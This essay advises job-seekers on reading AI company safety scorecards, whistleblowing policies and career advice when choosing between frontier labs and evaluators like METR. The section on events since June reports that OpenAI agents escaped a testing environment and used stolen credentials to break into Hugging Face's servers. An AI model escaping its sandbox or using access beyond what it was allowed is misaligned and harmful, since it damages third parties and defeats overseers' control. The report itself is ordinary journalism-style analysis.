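Mistral's complaint that the Index penalises open models has some basis. One indicator is whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very difficult once anyone can download the model. In December 2025 the institute also advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing its weights. Mistral told Axios that open models are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe, because outsiders can examine them.

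But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's F. The company hasn't published a safety framework, although Stelling and colleagues list it among the companies that committed to one at the Seoul summit. It didn't answer the institute's survey either. Mistral could publish a framework and answer the survey while still releasing its weights.

Comparisons with Chinese companies need more caution. Hardin acknowledged that the Index rewards self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates AI. The institute responded in the next edition by giving reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules relevant to each domain. This should make the grading fairer, but reviewers still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying the law.

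All three groups also depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) discusses several projects that score AI companies, including AI Lab Watch, and concludes that the lack of transparency about internal practices limits all of them. The Future of Life Institute says it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor safety work. It tries to choose indicators where public evidence shows a real difference between companies, so some important practices get little or no attention.

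Outside testing only partly solves this. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests, and that payments from Google DeepMind and OpenAI made their outside testers less independent. The Index includes results from four sets of standard safety tests that don't rely on a company's own account. For much of the rest, the scorecard makers read the same company documents, so they can all miss a problem that a company leaves out.

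## Using the scores when choosing between jobs

For someone with offers from two AI companies, joining the one with the higher grade makes sense only if both jobs are worth doing and their value depends mainly on the company. A candidate should settle those two points before comparing scores.

### Deciding whether any frontier developer is acceptable

Some company will rank first for safety even if all the companies in the ranking are reckless. The AI Safety Index partly addresses this by grading companies against fixed standards. On the Future of Life Institute's scale for governance, for example, a B allows only minor gaps in enforcement or transparency, while a C means a company has basic mechanisms that are unclear or inconsistent. Anthropic ranks first overall with a C+, which is a mediocre grade. But even fixed standards for safety practices don't settle whether it is right to help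 build more powerful AI at all.

Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that working at an AI lab is wrong even for safety researchers, because engineers are making models more complex faster than anyone can learn to contain them, and techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products. Remmelt adds that managers can move a researcher onto commercial work, and that a visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic people and lobby politicians.

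Safety work and commercial work overlap. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly. 80,000 Hours says this has helped developers control their models and has arguably sped up the whole field.

In the comments on the post, Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Shiller thought worried employees could keep track of what the companies were doing, influence their colleagues over lunch and blow the whistle on reckless behaviour. Remmelt called whistleblowing the crux, saying that safety staff might do more good than harm if they exposed bad practices, but doubted that they would.

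80,000 Hours' verdict on working at a frontier developer is "it's complicated". It thinks people should usually avoid work whose main effect is to speed up progress, but guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk overall. It also considers whether an unusually responsible company could do good by staying ahead of careless ones. This requires such a company to exist, and a top grade of D+ for existential safety is some evidence that none does.

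80,000 Hours gives little weight to some applicants' argument that somebody else would do the job anyway, because a company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate. If the work is harmful, doing it better would cause more harm.

80,000 Hours wrote most of this in 2024, when it thought very powerful AI might arrive "in the next few decades". In its *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager considers it quite plausible within five years. Shorter timelines make safety work more urgent, but they also make each month lost to faster development matter more, so they don't settle the argument.

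Anyone who agrees with Remmelt doesn't need the scorecards and can look for work outside the AI labs. 80,000 Hours suggests government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, think tanks such as RAND, and nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research.

### Working out how much the company matters

80,000 Hours guesses that keeping powerful systems secure is good however responsible the company is, but that the value of communications work very much depends on the company. A thief can do as much damage with a model stolen from a careless company as with one stolen from a careful company. Communications staff mostly help the company get what it wants. 80,000 Hours puts product, marketing, sales, fundraising and operations in the same group as communications, and advises against these jobs unless the candidate can "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good.

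Safety research is somewhere in between. A researcher who publishes a better way to detect scheming has helped other companies even if their own employer ignores it. If the work is useful only once the employer adopts it, the employer's conduct matters much more.

In 2023 Remmelt complained to 80,000 Hours staff that their job board listed jobs such as IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic without warning applicants about the companies. 80,000 Hours removed a few listings and linked the companies' entries to its career review, but defended some non-safety jobs as good career steps.

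Raemon's *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (2024) went further. It accepted that some people might do useful work at OpenAI, but thought this took so much skill and background knowledge that a job board shouldn't steer people there. The board's manager replied that it had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work. The manager argued that security staff would still do useful work at a reckless company, since even that company wouldn't want competitors to get its models. The manager also said that a listing wasn't an endorsement of the company, but several commenters answered that job-seekers would take it as one.

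The policy has since stayed much the same. The board's page about the company, 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, recommends almost no roles there because of concerns about OpenAI's safety record. The page, which predates the October dismissals described below, listed 30 jobs in safety, policy and security. 80,000 Hours says it is confident only about the safety and security jobs, so a policy job's place on the list is a weak endorsement. It also invites anyone with an offer from OpenAI to ask for career advice.

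### Reading the parts that fit the role

The overall grade is most useful for jobs that help the whole company. For other jobs, a candidate will learn more from a few specific items:

| Role | What to read |
|---|---|
| Safety research | Index: technical safety research, existential safety strategy, reporting culture |
| Testing models for danger | Index: dangerous capability evaluations, external testing before release |
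| Security | SaferAI: risk treatment; AI Lab Watch: extreme security (2025 only) |
| Policy | Index: company structure, engagement on safety regulation |
| Product, sales or communications | Index: current harms, existential safety, overall grade |

A safety researcher may one day need to report a danger that managers would prefer to ignore. For the Index, the Future of Life Institute scored each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items, from 0 to 10. These are the average and some of the items that differ most:

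| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 29 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Protects reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protects responsible disclosure to the media | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Says secrecy agreements can't block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Confirms receipt of a report within seven days | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

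The top three companies have almost the same average, but their policies protect different things. A zero can also mean the institute found no information. No company got any points for watching for retaliation after an investigation ends, when an employee may need protection most.

California's SB 53, a state law, provides some protection whatever the company's policy. Covered employees can report catastrophic dangers to the authorities without retaliation, and companies must give them an anonymous internal channel. A candidate should ask whether the job would be covered.

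According to the survey answers in the Index's appendix, Anthropic lets employees inquire informally about possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Meta is writing a procedure for reporting AI dangers. Every report at Meta would end up with its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. An employee with a complaint about one of those executives would want to know who else would see it.

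Companies' records can look worse than their policies. Meta obtained an emergency ruling that exposes a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, to a $50,000 fine each time she breaks her non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a planned erotica feature, though the company said the reason was sexual discrimination. A Google DeepMind engineer says Google dismissed him unfairly after he protested against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. An outsider can't tell who is right in the disputed cases, but a candidate can ask employees how their colleagues reacted.

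To measure research output, the institute counted the safety papers relevant to extreme risks that each company published from 2023 to May 2026. Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and xAI none. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic went from 7 papers a year to 20, while Google DeepMind went from 13 to 9. Without knowing how many researchers each company has, a candidate can't tell whether the differences come from team size or from limits on publishing. The survey included a question on staff numbers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams without giving any numbers.

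A researcher can also get some support from these companies without joining one. Anthropic runs a four-month fellowship with funding and mentors, OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research, and a Google DeepMind fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. But Anthropic and OpenAI reserve the deepest access to their models for selected outside testers, so some research is easier as an employee.

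### Catching up on events since June

The current Index only covers evidence up to 3 June, so it leaves out a lot about OpenAI. In July the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

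In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed all three were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that the way OpenAI had communicated about the firings would discourage open disagreement.

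OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for an outsider to judge whether the dismissals were fair. The case still matters to anyone considering a safety job there because, by both accounts, staff can lose their jobs over how they handle sensitive information. A whistleblowing policy might not have helped Korbak, who by his own account was doing assigned work. A candidate should ask OpenAI what its safety staff may tell outside evaluators, who approves it, and whether the rules have changed since October.

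On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Delaying a model is expensive, so this is better evidence than a statement of values. But it is a single decision, and it doesn't restore the pause commitment Anthropic gave up earlier in the year. Candidates also have reason to look into a video about an Anthropic whistleblower's testimony, which accompanies CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), because the Index lists no known whistleblowing cases at Anthropic.

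Someone with an offer from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI should search news published since June for resignations from the safety team, changes to the safety framework and models released before testing was finished. An hour is enough to find most of what the newspapers have covered.

### Asking staff what outsiders can't see

A candidate can start by comparing computing power, which safety researchers need to run large experiments. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Several senior members left in spring 2024, reportedly in part because the team hadn't received it, and OpenAI then dissolved the team. Because a lab may not deliver what it promises, a candidate should ask how much computing power their prospective team used last month.

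A candidate can ask who approves papers, when that person last refused one, and who can stop a release. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear whether anyone at Google DeepMind can halt a release without the executives' agreement. Employees may be able to describe the last time a safety concern delayed a model, and it is also informative if nobody on the team can think of an example.

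The institute's ideal is a company where at least 70% of staff say in an anonymous survey that they can raise safety concerns without fear. A candidate can ask whether the company runs such a survey and what the result was. It is also worth asking former employees who are free to talk. One company told the institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures, but that they made exceptions for reports made internally or to regulators. Candidates should ask to see any such clauses before signing, since an exception for regulators may not cover disclosures to a journalist or a nonprofit like METR.

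It's also worth deciding in advance what would justify quitting. 80,000 Hours warns that high pay, and pay that rises the longer someone stays, can keep people in a job after they think they should leave. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. A researcher might decide to leave if the company moves them to product work for more than three months, or releases a model over the safety team's written objection. Giving a list of these reasons to a friend outside the company makes it harder to quietly revise them later, as does having enough savings to live on for six months.

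### An example with three offers

Suppose Ruth has spent six years at a cybersecurity company, first testing clients' networks and then explaining its products to buyers. She has three job offers. xAI wants her to protect its model weights, Anthropic wants her in product marketing, and METR wants her to research how well AI models can hack. In the Index, xAI has an F and Anthropic has the highest grade. METR isn't on any of the scorecards because it doesn't build frontier models.

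Ruth has read Remmelt's case against working at any frontier developer and isn't convinced, so she is still considering all three offers. If she had agreed with it, only the METR offer would be left.

The marketing job would mainly help Anthropic sell more, which would help pay for more powerful models. Ruth would need to be confident that Anthropic's success is good for the world. She likes the training delay but is troubled by the lost pause commitment and the reviewers' finding that Anthropic has no explicit strategy for controlling far more capable AI. She puts this offer last, though someone who trusted Anthropic's leadership more could reasonably put it higher.

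xAI's F matters less for a security job. Its 5% for risk treatment in SaferAI's assessment suggests there may be a lot for her to improve. It may also mean that xAI doesn't care much about the problem and would give her little authority. She asks who the head of security reports to, how large the team is, and whether it has ever delayed a launch. She also checks that she would really be protecting model weights, and not mostly office laptops.

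For METR, Ruth's main concern is whether its researchers can see enough and publish what they find. The Index doesn't grade METR, but its survey helps with this question. OpenAI told the institute that it has no financial ties to METR beyond giving testers free model access. But a non-disclosure agreement covers the results of pre-release tests, and testers need OpenAI's approval to publish them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have the final say over what their own reports include about outside tests. Ruth asks METR what it has had to leave out, and whether OpenAI's staff have become more careful about talking to it since October.

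If METR's answers are good, Ruth should probably go there, with xAI second and Anthropic third, even though xAI got an F and Anthropic a C+. Taking the METR job first also keeps more options open, because independent evaluators may worry about applicants who still own shares in an AI company, as 80,000 Hours warns. Her order could change if METR had another candidate just as good and xAI had nobody else who could do the security work.

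### Whether applicants can press companies to improve

Some people hope that scorecards will also influence companies through the job market. If good candidates avoid companies with low scores, those companies will have to improve their safety practices to hire them. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring at frontier developers as a sign that they are short of talent. This gives some support to the idea that losing a strong candidate should hurt a company.

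Employees have forced AI companies to change course. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, staff threatened to leave, and he was soon back in charge with a new board. But their threat had little to do with safety, and it brought back a leader whom the board had accused of dishonesty. The safety researchers who resigned in 2024 had less success, since OpenAI closed their team. After a public outcry that year, however, OpenAI stopped pressing departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements.

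All of these people already worked at the company or had just left. Employees can threaten to leave together and say why, while applicants usually decide alone and in private, so their influence is probably weaker and hard to measure. A company may also respond by raising its score in the easiest way, for example by answering a survey or publishing a policy it already had. Remmelt's worry about safety teams applies here too, because a better grade could help a company recruit idealistic people without making its models safer.

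Avoiding low-scoring companies could make them less safe. If every cautious engineer turns down xAI, the people who work there will be less likely to object when something goes wrong. For a job like Ruth's, this is a reason not to reject a company on its grade alone.

The pressure is most likely to work when a company knows why it is losing people. A candidate who turns down Meta because of its non-disparagement agreements, for instance, should tell the recruiter so. Otherwise Meta will probably assume a competitor offered more money.
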